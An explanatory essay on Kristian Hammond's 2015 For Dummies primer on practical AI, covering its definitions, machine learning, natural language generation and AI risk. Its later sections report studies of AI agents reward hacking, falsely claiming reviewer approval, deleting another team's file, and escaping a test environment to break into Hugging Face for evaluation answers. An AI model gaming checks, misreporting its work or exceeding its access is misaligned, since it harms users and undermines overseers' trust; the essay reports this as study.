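# Kristian Hammond's "Practical Artificial Intelligence For Dummies" (Narrative Science Edition, 2015)

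## What the book is and how it tells readers to recognise AI

*Practical Artificial Intelligence For Dummies*, Narrative Science Edition, is a free primer on artificial intelligence (AI) for business readers by the American computer scientist Kristian Hammond. It runs to about 40 pages in six chapters. Narrative Science, the Chicago software company that Hammond co-founded, announced it on 28 July 2015 as a printed book and a free download. The book is for people who are unsure what AI is but whose companies want to do something with it. Hammond told the local technology news site Built In Chicago in a launch statement that he hoped such people would learn to ask vendors the right questions and "not get bullied by sales pitches".

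### The sponsor and the author

Wiley owns the For Dummies series and produces short custom books under that brand for companies to use as marketing. According to Dummies' *Need Help Explaining Your Product's Value or Mechanics?*, the client first fills in a brief on its audience, objectives and messaging, then supplies source materials and matches them to the chapters of an outline. Wiley looks for an author or a "Dummifier", someone who makes the client's text clear and chatty enough for the brand. Printed copies follow 13 to 14 weeks after the table of contents is final. In a 2023 article for marketing departments, Dummies suggested giving the book to people who sign up on a website or attend a webinar, and listed new sales leads among the benefits. One client, the software company Thron, reported 8,000 downloads and 750 printed copies given away. Wiley's accounts of the service are recent,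 and the arrangements in 2015 may have differed in detail.

Narrative Science sold a product in the field its book explains. Its software, Quill, selects facts from data and states them in prose, a process known as natural language generation (NLG). The company's announcement lists three things a reader will learn, including how AI "communicates by processing and generating natural language". Readers therefore have reason to check the book's claims in favour of NLG carefully, though the company's commercial interest does not make its explanations wrong.

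Hammond was writing about his own field. He studied philosophy at Yale and earned a doctorate in computer science there in 1986, according to Morris (2025) in *Riding the AI Wave*, and he has taught at Northwestern University since 1998. He and his Northwestern colleague Larry Birnbaum launched Narrative Science in 2010, and Salesforce bought it in 2021. Built In Chicago also says he founded the AI laboratory at Northwestern. This is probably a mistake, since Chicago Booth's profile *Kristian Hammond* and Northwestern University's *Hammond's Artificial Intelligence Tips Featured in eWeek* both place the laboratory he founded at the University of Chicago.

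### A definition by results

Chapter 1 defines AI in very similar terms to *What is artificial intelligence?*, a column Hammond wrote for the trade magazine Computerworld on 10 April 2015. The column may have been one of the book's sources, but this is a guess from the dates. If Wiley kept to its usual schedule, the book's table of contents was being settled at about that time.

In the column, Hammond calls AI a sub-field of computer science that aims to make computers do what people normally do, particularly the things we associate with acting intelligently. He therefore counts a program as AI if it does something we would consider intelligent in a human. The program has to be smart, but "it doesn't have to be smart like us", so how it does the task doesn't matter.

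This test goes back to the field's founders. Hammond credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with coining the field's name in 1956, and McCarthy described the aim as getting machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Marvin Minsky spoke of things that "would require intelligence if done by men". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes both and objects that they avoid the question of whether an act that shows intelligence in a person also shows it in a machine. Hammond avoids it too, but his purposes don't require an answer. A firm that buys software to plan its delivery routes wants short routes, whether or not the software really thinks.

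### Strong, weak and practical AI

Hammond divides the people who build AI into three camps, according to how closely they want their machines to match human thought. This division is based on method, which his definition of AI sets aside.

Hammond uses "strong AI" to mean the attempt to simulate human reasoning so faithfully that the system would also explain how people think. When he wrote the column, he knew of no real example. Weak AI is the attempt to perform a task by any method that works. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played master-level chess, but not the way people do, so nobody learned anything about human thought from it.

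Some work falls between these, using human reasoning as a guide without trying to copy it. The column simply calls this work "in-between", while the book calls it practical AI, the term on its cover. Hammond thinks most of the more powerful work happens here, and he cites IBM's question-answering system Watson and Google's work in deep learning, which is loosely inspired by the brain.

The middle camp is the hardest of the three to define, because "inspired by" doesn't specify how much human influence is enough. Even Deep Blue had some, since its programmers worked with grandmasters on what makes a position good. The consultant Roger Clarke says that AI workers now widely adopt the "inspired by" stance. If so, practical AI covers most of the field and distinguishes little within it. The camps also differ in what the builders were trying to do, which a customer cannot tell from the finished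 product.

Hammond uses "strong AI" differently from the philosopher John Searle, who drew the distinction between strong and weak AI in 1980. For Searle, strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things, and that its program therefore explains human cognition. Hammond keeps the requirement that the program explain human cognition, but does not require it to have a mind. The two also differ on "weak AI", which for Searle meant treating the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, one that lets researchers test their hypotheses more rigorously. Suppose a psychologist tests a theory of how schoolchildren learn subtraction by writing a program that subtracts just as they do, errors included. Hammond would call this strong AI, while Searle would call it weak AI as long as the psychologist does not claim that the program understands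 subtraction.

Clarke reports that many practitioners also use "strong AI" to mean the field's original ambition of replicating human intelligence, which they also call artificial general intelligence. A vendor who uses the phrase could mean any of these things, so it is worth asking which.

### Narrow and general AI

Hammond separates the breadth of an AI system from whether it is strong or weak. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as recommending films or recognising images, while general AI would reason about whatever came up. In Hammond's scheme, a narrow system can be weak or strong. Deep Blue was weak and narrow, while the subtraction program would be strong and very narrow. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a unit of an online course, also separates the distinction between narrow and general AI from the philosophers' debate over strong and weak AI.

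Hammond draws the line because he saw people mistake success in one area for progress across all intelligent behaviour. He writes that he would not necessarily want a system that is brilliant at finding the nearest petrol station to handle his medical diagnosis. The example is now dated, because a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, will take questions about both, and the boundary no longer falls neatly between products. But being good at directions is still poor evidence of being good at diagnosis, even when the same system offers both.

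### Why AI came back

By 2015 AI had a long record of disappointment. Clarke recalls Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which began in 1982 and failed over the next decade. A business reader who remembered such failures could reasonably ask why this time should be different, and the book gives five reasons. Computers had become far more powerful. There was much more data. Researchers had turned from general intelligence to specific problems. Programs increasingly learned rules from examples instead of having programmers write them by hand. And the field had come to accept systems that don't reason as people do.

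Hammond gave a shorter explanation in another Computerworld column in September 2015, *Why artificial intelligence is succeeding*. He argued that the core technologies "have not changed drastically" and that the earlier ones fell short because they needed computing capacity, data and speed that did not yet exist. This fits poorly with the fourth cause in the book, since a move from written rules to learned ones looks like a change of technique.

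The two accounts are compatible. Neural networks and statistical models, which learn from examples, are on the column's own list of approaches that had risen and fallen before. So the idea of learning rules was already old, but it had lacked enough examples and machines fast enough to use them. On that reading, the first two causes matter most, and the fourth is largely their result. The turn to specific problems is more independent because it was a change of ambition. Clarke describes the same change when he says that many practitioners divorced themselves from the original grand challenge. The fifth cause nearly restates Hammond's definition, since developers can use whatever works once nobody minds how a program gets its result.

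### Asking a phone for pizza

Hammond divides the work of an intelligent system into sensing, reasoning and acting, and follows one request through a phone assistant such as Apple's Siri. In the example, the user says "I want pizza!" Hammond gives it at length in a second column, from May 2015, which the magazine CIO also carried (CIO's *The AI ecosystem*).

The first step is sensing. The phone records a sound wave, and speech recognition software turns it into a string of words. Apple used a product from Nuance for this, while Microsoft and Google had built their own. The assistant now has the same text it would have if the user had typed it, but it has not yet interpreted the words.

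The software then does a little reasoning. It finds the word "pizza", which its definitions mark as a food, and no word such as "recipe", which would suggest that the speaker wants to cook. It infers that the speaker is looking for a restaurant that serves pizza. Hammond calls this "fairly lightweight language processing". Taken literally, the same rule would misread "pizza gives me heartburn" as a request for a restaurant.

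The assistant then gets the phone's position from GPS, looks up restaurants that serve pizza and ranks them by distance, rating or price, perhaps favouring a place the user already seems to like. It puts the result into a sentence or two, which is a small NLG task, and speech software reads the answer aloud. The book's term for this whole last stage, "acting", suits it better than the column's "communicating", since most of the stage is looking things up and ranking them.

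The example also shows that one product can be broad in some parts and narrow in others. Its speech recognition and speech output can handle nearly anything a user might say, but it can perform only a short list of tasks. Hammond admits that the assistants of the time were brittle and ran a web search instead when a request wasn't on the list.

Hammond places the intelligence in the choice of task, in working out what the user wants the phone to do. The programmer Patrick van Bergen (2017) looked at a similar request, for good Japanese restaurants nearby. He thought Siri probably just matched a keyword like "restaurants" and passed the query to another service, so that Apple Maps did the intelligent part. He was inferring this from the outside, and his account of the mechanics hardly differs from Hammond's. They disagree about which step is intelligent, and the definition can't settle this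 because it applies to "any program", whereas what people buy is usually several programs joined together, some of them from other companies.

### What the definition lets in

A spreadsheet passes the test as Hammond words it, because most people would think a person clever who could add up ten thousand figures without a mistake. Ordinary usage leaves the spreadsheet out, though. *Artificial Intelligence from Idea to Implementation* (2024) observes that people tend to use the term for things that are hard for computers, such as spoken conversation, and not for calculation, which computers already do well. On that usage, things stop being AI as computers get good at them, which is known as the "AI effect". Hammond's test doesn't change as computers improve, and he defends counting film recommendations as AI on these grounds in *The AI ecosystem*. Netflix finds customers with similar tastes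 and suggests what they liked, much as someone might choose a present for a friend by thinking of another friend who is like them. Because the system does only this, he says, we forget that the job takes intelligence.

The test is vague because it depends on what "we" would "normally" think of as intelligent, and people differ about that. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* goes further and says that defining AI is impossible, partly because nobody really understands human intelligence. One way round the difficulty is to stop using human intelligence as the standard. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) defines AI as a branch of computer science that studies intelligence by synthesising it, and treats intelligence as a spectrum on which the human brain has no special status, though it remains a natural benchmark. Although this describes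 the science more neatly, it is less useful to someone in a sales meeting, who has a fair idea of what a competent employee can do but no way to measure where a system falls on the spectrum.

Hammond's readers would need this definition in sales meetings. Hammond complains about the many marketing names that vendors had found for "smart". One such name was "cognitive computing", which Petrocelli (2016), in *Dream Big, But Start Small with Artificial Intelligence*, attributed to a wish to escape the unwanted associations that AI had picked up from a century of science fiction. The definition works well against such labels because the buyer can ignore the name and ask what the product does that would take intelligence in a person. If the vendor has no answer, the buyer can conclude that the product is intelligent in name only.

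The definition works less well against the opposite trick, which CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* calls "AI washing", where businesses adopt the AI label with little or no connection to the technology. Even a spreadsheet meets the definition, so it will not catch many of them. It also doesn't rank the products that qualify. Quill qualifies easily, since companies pay analysts to pick the important facts out of a table and write them up, but a crude rival that filled numbers into fixed sentences would qualify too. To tell the two apart, a buyer has to ask how each one works, which the definition leaves out.

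## Working out whether a system learns, reasons or writes

Chapters 3 to 5 explain how AI systems work. Hammond suggests that buyers ask what a product learns and how it uses what it has learned. In machine learning, a system derives its rules or weights from examples. In reasoning, it applies rules or weights to the facts of a case to reach a conclusion. A product can do a lot of one and little of the other. A tax program reasons at length with rules that people wrote, but learns nothing. A program that labels photographs may have learned from millions of them, but it draws only one short conclusion about each.

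### Why deduction is not enough

Deduction applies general rules to known facts to reach conclusions that must be true if the rules and facts are. If every invoice over £10,000 needs a director's signature, then an invoice for £12,000 needs one. Hammond finds pure deduction too limited as a basis for intelligent systems. Few useful rules about customers or markets hold without exception. For example, some customers who miss three payments don't default, so we can't be certain that the next one will.

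Hammond points out in *What is artificial intelligence?* that people reach conclusions all the time without hard and fast rules, by collecting evidence. His book calls the machine version evidence-based reasoning. This kind of reasoning can reach a wrong conclusion even when all the evidence is right, so a buyer needs to know how often that happens.

### Similar customers

The simplest kind of evidence is similarity, and the book's examples are Amazon's and Netflix's recommendations. Suppose Ann has rated three films 5, 4 and 1. Bob gave the same films 5, 5 and 1, and Carla gave them 1, 2 and 5. The squared differences from Ann's ratings add up to 1 for Bob and 36 for Carla, so Bob's ratings are closer to Ann's. Bob also loved a fourth film, so the system suggests it to Ann.

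A system like this learns little more than a record of who liked what. It looks up the nearest match in that record and doesn't need a theory of why anyone likes westerns. It has no ratings to match when a new customer hasn't rated any films, and it can infer the wrong tastes from a customer who was buying a present for someone else.

### Is it a duck?

Categorising means deciding which group something belongs to, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or honest. The system learns what members of each group tend to look like and compares the new case with both. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *A Simple Approach to Binary Classification*, the aim is to pick the class that is more probable given the evidence. It is usually easier to estimate how probable the evidence is given each class, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each class is given the evidence.

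The book's example of adding up evidence is the old saying about the duck: if something walks, quacks and looks like one, it probably is one. A method called Naive Bayes puts a number on "probably". For a duck D, anything else D̄, and features f₁ to fₙ, the formula is:

$$P(D \mid f_1,\dots,f_n)=\frac{P(D)\prod_i P(f_i\mid D)}{P(D)\prod_i P(f_i\mid D)+P(\bar D)\prod_i P(f_i\mid \bar D)}$$

P(D) is the prior, the share of ducks among the things the system encounters. This example uses 0.2, which is invented, as are the other numbers below.

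| Feature | Probability for ducks | Probability for other things | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks like a duck | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Quacks like a duck | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Looks like a duck | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

For ducks, the prior times the three probabilities is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.1296. For everything else, it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0008. The probability of a duck is therefore 0.1296 / 0.1304, or about 0.994. The quack, the strongest single feature, gives only 0.8 on its own.

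The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each group. It assumes, for example, that among things that aren't ducks, the way something walks is unrelated to whether it quacks. Real features are seldom independent in this way. In the extreme case, whatever quacks like a duck also walks and looks like one, so the walk and the looks add no information once the quack is known, and the true probability is 0.8. Naive Bayes still gives 0.994, because it counts the same evidence three times.

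"Duck" is the better guess either way, so the error does no harm if the user only wants a label, but it matters a good deal if the user acts on the number. A bank that blocked cards whenever its software was 99% sure of fraud would expect to be wrong at most one time in a hundred, but with evidence like this it would be wrong one time in five.

### Watson and deep learning

According to the book, IBM's Watson answers a question by applying many weighted rules to each possible answer. It adds up the weights of the rules that fit and picks the answer with the highest total. The rules match patterns in thousands of pieces of text, and each match provides a little evidence.

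This method is similar to the duck example, because taking the logarithms of the ratios in the table turns multiplication into addition, which makes Naive Bayes a sum of weights too. A system that adds up weights can also count the same evidence more than once, for instance when fifty web pages have copied the same mistake. Some answer always has the highest total, even when all the candidates are poor, so Watson's level of confidence matters as well as its answer.

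A buyer should ask where the weights come from. If experts set them, the system reasons but has not learned. If a program worked them out from old questions with known answers, the system has learned what counts as good evidence for questions of that kind, which may not apply in another field. Hammond said in Gray's *The Three Game Changers of Machine Learning* (2014) that configuring Watson for new domains was still a bottleneck for IBM.

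Deep learning also uses weights, but far more of them. The system is a network of simple units in layers, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. The book describes training as a long series of small changes to these weights. After each example or batch of examples, the training program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight in the direction that would reduce the error.

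In an example with one weight, an input of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give an output of 1. If the right answer is 1.4, the error is 0.4. A common rule changes the weight by the error times the input times a small "learning rate", here 0.1. The weight rises by 0.4 × 2 × 0.1 to 0.58, and the output rises to 1.16. A second pass brings the output to about 1.26. The steps are small because a change that suits one example can make the results worse for others.

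In the duck example, a person had to choose walking and quacking as the features to measure. A deep learning network finds its own features, which Hammond describes in his column as learning layers of representations. This helps most with images and speech, where people recognise things easily but struggle to write down how they do it.

The book also describes an "unsupervised mode", in which the network learns without anyone supplying the right answers. It covers only one design, the autoencoder, which compresses its input through a narrow layer and is trained to rebuild it, so the input serves as the right answer. Unsupervised learning is much broader and includes methods that don't use neural networks, such as some that group customers by what they buy. A vendor who says that a product learns "unsupervised" might mean an autoencoder or one of these other methods.

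### Joining learning to reasoning

When a network recognises a suspicious payment, the response still depends on the bank's policy, the law and perhaps how long the person has been a customer. Hammond (2017), in *Why this company will help change the future of artificial intelligence*, wrote that companies kept asking him how to fit learning systems into their existing business rules. He described the problem as joining systems that "think fast" to strategies that require people to "think slow", and he worried that companies would become disenchanted with AI if nobody solved it.

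Hammond put his hopes in Elemental Cognition, a company founded by David Ferrucci, who had led the work on Watson. He suspected that Ferrucci would build a system to draw inferences from the outputs of machine learning. Hammond thought the science already existed and only the engineering was missing.

Much of the progress since then has come from the learning side. Two years later Hammond (2019) noted in his slides that nearly all current AI work rested on successes in machine learning. Large language models now do a good deal of reasoning with their learned weights, without a separate reasoning engine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. Here a learned system proposes the steps and strict deduction accepts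 or rejects them. So strict deduction, which Hammond found too limited, is very useful as a check, at least in mathematics, where rules hold without exception, as only some of a company's rules do.

### What a system has to understand

Hammond divides natural language understanding (NLU), the work of getting meaning out of language, into syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Syntax is the structure of a sentence. In the question "Can you tell me which branch lost money last month?", "which branch" is the subject of "lost", and the clause from "which" to "month" is the object of "tell". Semantics is what the words mean, so "lost money" becomes a negative profit and "last month" becomes a start and end date. Pragmatics is what the speaker wants, which here is the name of the branch, although the question literally asks whether the listener is able to give it.

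The pizza request in the previous section needed hardly any of this, since the phone could rely on a few key words. Hammond told a conference audience that machines use words but "struggle with language", according to MIT Technology Review. That is much less true now. A large language model handles ordinary questions like the one about the branch without a separate stage for syntax or pragmatics. It can still misinterpret a question, and the error is then harder to trace to a particular stage.

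### How Quill gets from data to text

As the book describes it, advanced natural language generation (NLG) selects the facts worth reporting, orders them and then words them for a particular audience. A simple template skips most of this and prints "Sales in Leeds rose by 2%" whether the rise is a record or random variation.

Stuart Frankel, Narrative Science's chief executive, drew the same contrast in Manis's *5 Q’s for Stuart Frankel, CEO and Co-founder of Narrative Science*. He said that before Quill writes, it characterises events, looks for relationships between them and uses statistics to decide which are significant. This analysis separates Quill from the crude rival, a distinction that the book's definition of AI does not make.

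The system starts from the report's purpose and works backwards to the analysis and data it needs. Frankel told SiliconANGLE (2015) that a report on a customer's investments, for example, should compare their performance with a goal, benchmarks and similar investors. The audience affects the wording. In OpenView's *Emerging Tech Roundup with Kris Hammond, Narrative Science* (2015), Hammond explained that a private investor and a fund manager would get the same analysis, but the investor's version would describe performance in plain words, while the manager's would be more technical and more careful about regulation.

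The gain is mostly in volume. Hammond said Forbes staff writers could produce a couple of hundred company earnings previews in a season, spending a couple of hours on each. Quill wrote each one in about a second and could produce thousands. He and Frankel called its prose indistinguishable from a person's, a claim worth checking on samples from a buyer's own data.

Quill doesn't learn very much, by its makers' own account. Frankel said the company configured it to mimic the decisions an analyst would make, along with the tone and the order of information. Hammond said people who knew how to write did the configuring and even picked the collections of words. Quill reasons about data and writes, but people supplied most of what it knew. That is fine, and may be an advantage for a bank's reports, but the book's question about learning suits some other products better than Quill, the sponsor's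 own.

### How a language model writes, and what goes wrong

A large language model instead uses what it has learned about which words tend to follow which in context. It adds a word or part of a word to the text so far, then repeats. It can also select facts and plan their order, but nothing in the basic process requires the figures in its text to match the data, so its typical error is a fluent sentence with a wrong number.

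Quill's errors can come from its data, its configuration or its wording. Frankel admitted that, given incorrect data, it does no better than a person would. If the people who configured it forgot that a branch was closed for repairs, it may report a collapse in sales. It also needs structured data, and Hammond said that some organisations wanted reports for which they had only text. James Kotecki of Automated Insights, another NLG company, told Communications of the ACM that changing one word or adding an adjective can create a factual error. Replacing "to" with "by" in "profits fell to £2 million", for example, changes the size of the fall.

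Hammond has since combined the two routes. *Satyrn* (Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes a system that computes facts from a database, turns them into simple text and gives them to a language model to write up. Over 86% of the claims in its reports were accurate, compared with 57% for GPT-4 Code Interpreter, which could write and run its own programs to analyse the data. Satyrn stayed accurate even with much smaller language models, so the gain seems to come from the prepared facts. Still, about one claim in seven was wrong, which is too many for most financial reports. The models tested are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

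### Does breadth cost depth?

Hammond also claims that the more kinds of task a system covers, the less well it must do each of them. This was a reasonable view in 2015, when people had to configure Quill for each kind of report and Watson for each new field. With a fixed number of engineers, every added field took time from the rest. Large language models changed this trade-off, because a single course of training covers law, chemistry and football.

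Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, is a fair test of Hammond's claim because it demands both breadth and depth. *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (University of Sydney, 2026) reports that the best leading model scored 8% when the exam came out in early 2025, so the models did look broad and shallow then. The article argues that such benchmarks measure performance on tasks, not intelligence. That may be right, but Hammond's claim is about performance on tasks. The score is no guide to current models, however. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, had solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices, which is hard to reconcile with shallowness.

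Results on easy questions give Hammond some support. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because each set of variants started from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, a model that gets each answer right 97% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 74% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent.

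These failures do not look like a result of the system's breadth, since one would expect breadth to spread the losses more evenly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues counted, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", and "jagged" seems a better word than "shallow". Jaggedness also makes a model harder for a buyer to judge, because one that succeeds at difficult work may still be unable to count mugs.

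A narrower version of Hammond's claim holds up better. Northeastern University's *Depth Over Breadth* (2026) accepts that general models have achieved breadth, but argues that the next gains need industry-specific knowledge, which is harder to find in public data. A model's training data may include a great deal about insurance but nothing about how a particular insurer settles its claims. Someone at the company still has to supply that information, much as Narrative Science's customers did for Quill.

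## Judging whether AI is a tool or a threat

Hammond's book came out while several famous people were warning that AI might destroy humanity. In October 2014 Elon Musk called it "our greatest existential threat" and compared building thinking machines to "summoning the demon". Two months later Stephen Hawking said that full AI could end the human race, and in 2015 Bill Gates said he was concerned about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence*, a New York Times article from July 2015, collects these warnings. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, gives Hawking's reason that machines could redesign themselves much faster than living things evolve.

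Narrative Science, the book's publisher, promised in its launch announcement to set the story straight amid "so much hype, fear and confusion".

### The book's reassurance

The book opens with the fear of AI and jokes about "robot masters". Hammond suggests we should instead be frightened that we may not know enough to evaluate these systems. He points out that useful AI is already all around us and works as a partner under human direction. His remedy for the fear is therefore to understand AI.

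The appeal to everyday AI relies on the book's broad definition, which counts film recommendations. Those are harmless enough, but Hawking was talking about "full" AI and Gates about superintelligence, so the safety of everyday systems doesn't address their concerns. Still, most of Hammond's readers were looking for everyday AI products, and for them the answer was sensible.

"Under human direction" fairly describes how companies used AI products in 2015, but that is no reason to expect more capable systems to stay under human direction, which was the point in dispute.

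Understanding AI does not reliably remove the fear of it, either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, knew far more about AI than Hammond's readers, and he took the risk seriously. Sherman quotes five experts who thought such worries overblown. One of them, Michael Littman of Brown University, called predictions of computers turning on us "simply not realistic", though he worried about trading algorithms crashing the economy. These people disagreed about the future, and knowing more about how Watson weighs evidence would not have settled their disagreement.

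In the August 2015 blog post *Narrative Science's AI Beliefs*, a reader writes that the book deals with popular fears in a "roundabout" way, without rebutting any specific one. The blogger also takes the company to believe that future AI will help workers rather than displace them, and that the real worry is black boxes, systems that give answers but not the reasons for them. This is one reader's interpretation, and the blogger corrected the post in January 2016 for "mistaken impressions about Narrative Science", without listing them.

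### What Hammond had said about killer AI

Seven months before the book, Hammond made a more direct argument, which the book leaves out, in *Why AI Isn’t Going to Kill You Or Steal Your Job*, McNulty's (2014) interview with him for the technology site Dataconomy. He accepted the premise behind the alarm about AI and expected "complete AI", with machines at least as intelligent as people, "maybe in my lifetime".

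Hammond was not worried about such a system, because people would decide what went into its structure of goals. They would only need to make "don't kill everybody" one of the higher-priority goals. He was more afraid of New York being under water in 30 years. He also dismissed the idea that his own company's product, Quill, was a threat, asking whether it would "explain someone to death".

Musk had suggested regulation, and Hammond called the idea of starting then "absurdist", since the thing to be regulated was still only an idea. He thought the time to consider constraints would come when systems got closer to complete AI. He was partly right, because people drafting rules in 2014 would have had systems like Watson in mind and could hardly have planned for large language models. But the argument applies only to regulation. Musk had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute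 for research on preventing autonomous programs from going rogue, and such research may need to start decades early. Hammond also did not say how people would know when the time for constraints had come. By his own standard, it probably has, now that general models solve open problems in physics.

### Is the right goal enough?

The interview deals with systems that pursue goals, which the book's everyday examples don't cover. Quill follows a procedure that people configured and then stops. A system that pursues a goal picks its own steps, so the people who set the goal have not approved them. A good safety record for systems like Quill is therefore weak evidence about the safety of systems that pursue goals.

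Russell put the opposing case in the TimesLIVE article, using the well-known example of a program that becomes so good at making paper clips that it fills the world with them. Russell said the program lacks "a background value structure", meaning the other things people care about but don't think to mention when they ask for paper clips. He thought it a misunderstanding that there is "only a threat if there is consciousness", since the program can do this harm without being conscious or disliking anyone. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, likewise told people to fear a computer that is "competent in one very narrow area, to a bad degree".

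Hammond's goal, "Don't kill everybody", would not supply the missing values, because it allows a system to kill some people or to keep everyone alive in misery. He told McNulty that online dating accounted for a third of American marriages, so if he were an AI he would take over the matching and breed a calm human species "for the rest of time". He was joking, but his example is a counterexample to his own goal, because that AI would satisfy it and most of us would still want to switch the AI off. People could add more prohibitions, but they would have to think of each one in advance.

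Hammond could reply that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity should also be able to work out what people meant. This reply is stronger now than it was in 2014, because large language models can usually explain why nobody wants a planet full of paper clips. He could add that people will notice and correct mistakes in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine intelligence company Numenta and another of Sherman's five experts, was confident that "we can easily change direction" if new threats appeared.

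A system can represent what people want without acting on it. Hammond spoke as if someone would write the goals into the machine, but nobody does this in reinforcement learning, a common way of training current models. The training program rewards the model when its results pass some check, and if a shortcut also passes, training strengthens the shortcut. Developers therefore have to find the right goal and then get a trained system to pursue it, and they can fail at the second task even if they succeed at the first.

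### Agents that cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines "reward hacking" as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the rate of reward hacking by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

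One of Faisal's examples is similar to the paper clip scenario. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent did free up the space, but the user hadn't thought to say whose files mattered.

The gap between the two Google models suggests that the cheating rate depends heavily on how a developer builds and trains a model, which lends some support to Hammond's view that people can choose what they build. But even the model with the best score cheated in about one of every 125 runs, in tests designed to catch cheating.

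Agents also misbehave in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved the work. During a test in July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents got out of their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

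Supervising agents becomes harder when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The instruction may have raised these numbers, since an agent could take it to mean that passing the tests was all anyone wanted, but it is less clear why so many agents would repeat a cheat that a reviewer had rejected.

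None of this shows that AI threatens humanity. Most of the harm so far has been small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents. Its software rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a sloppy comment. To justify Hawking's fear, one would also have to show that agents could gain enough power to do irreversible harm on a vast scale and that people would fail to stop them.

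*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating in small matters is a warning about large ones. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA reports that Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. We don't know how far the pattern extends, and low-stakes tests can't measure it.

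The cheating is a reason not to end the discussion by calling AI a tool. Unlike a hammer, an agent can do what a request literally says while defeating its purpose. A buyer who gives an agent access to company files relies on it to respect unwritten limits, and with some models that would be a mistake in more than half of runs like Gray Swan's.

### Work and jobs

Hammond also told McNulty that AI would take over work, not jobs. Software would write the routine reports, and the analysts who used to write them would be free to explore the data and find new things.

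Whether analysts keep their jobs depends on how much exploring their employer wants. Suppose ten analysts spend 60% of their time on reports. Once software writes the reports, four people can do the rest of the team's work. To keep all ten busy, the firm has to want two and a half times as much of that other work. Some firms will, and some will keep four analysts. Hammond's distinction is useful for seeing what changes first, but we can't use it to predict how many analysts will keep their jobs. His argument is stronger for reports that no one would otherwise have written, such as most of Quill's thousands of earnings previews, because automating those took work from nobody.

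David Autor, an economist at MIT, supported his view, saying in Sherman's article that commentators overstated how far machines replace workers. Autor argued that people know more than they can tell. A skilled driver, for instance, can't write down everything that driving involves, so a programmer can't turn it into rules. This is a good argument about software that people write by hand, but a weaker one about machine learning, which doesn't need anyone to write the rules.

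The industry's own evidence from the time is thin. The headline of Narrative Science's *80 Percent of Business and Tech Leaders Say Artificial Intelligence Creates Jobs* (2015), published the month before the book, reports an opinion. The leaders who held it were hardly the people whose jobs were most at risk from automated reporting, and the company that surveyed them sold that automation.

### Black boxes and explanations

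The blog post's other theme, the black box, has held up better. The blogger argues that if a system can't give reasons, its users can't tell whether an answer is right or how to prevent the next mistake. The blogger adds that Narrative Science had already built a "logic trace" into Quill so that people could see why it made its choices. The book advises buyers to look for systems that explain themselves, but the claim about Quill comes from the blogger. In an IT World Canada directory entry, the company similarly said that Quill's narratives gave "complete transparency into how analytic decisions are made". This is a marketing claim, but a plausible one for a system whose rules people wrote.

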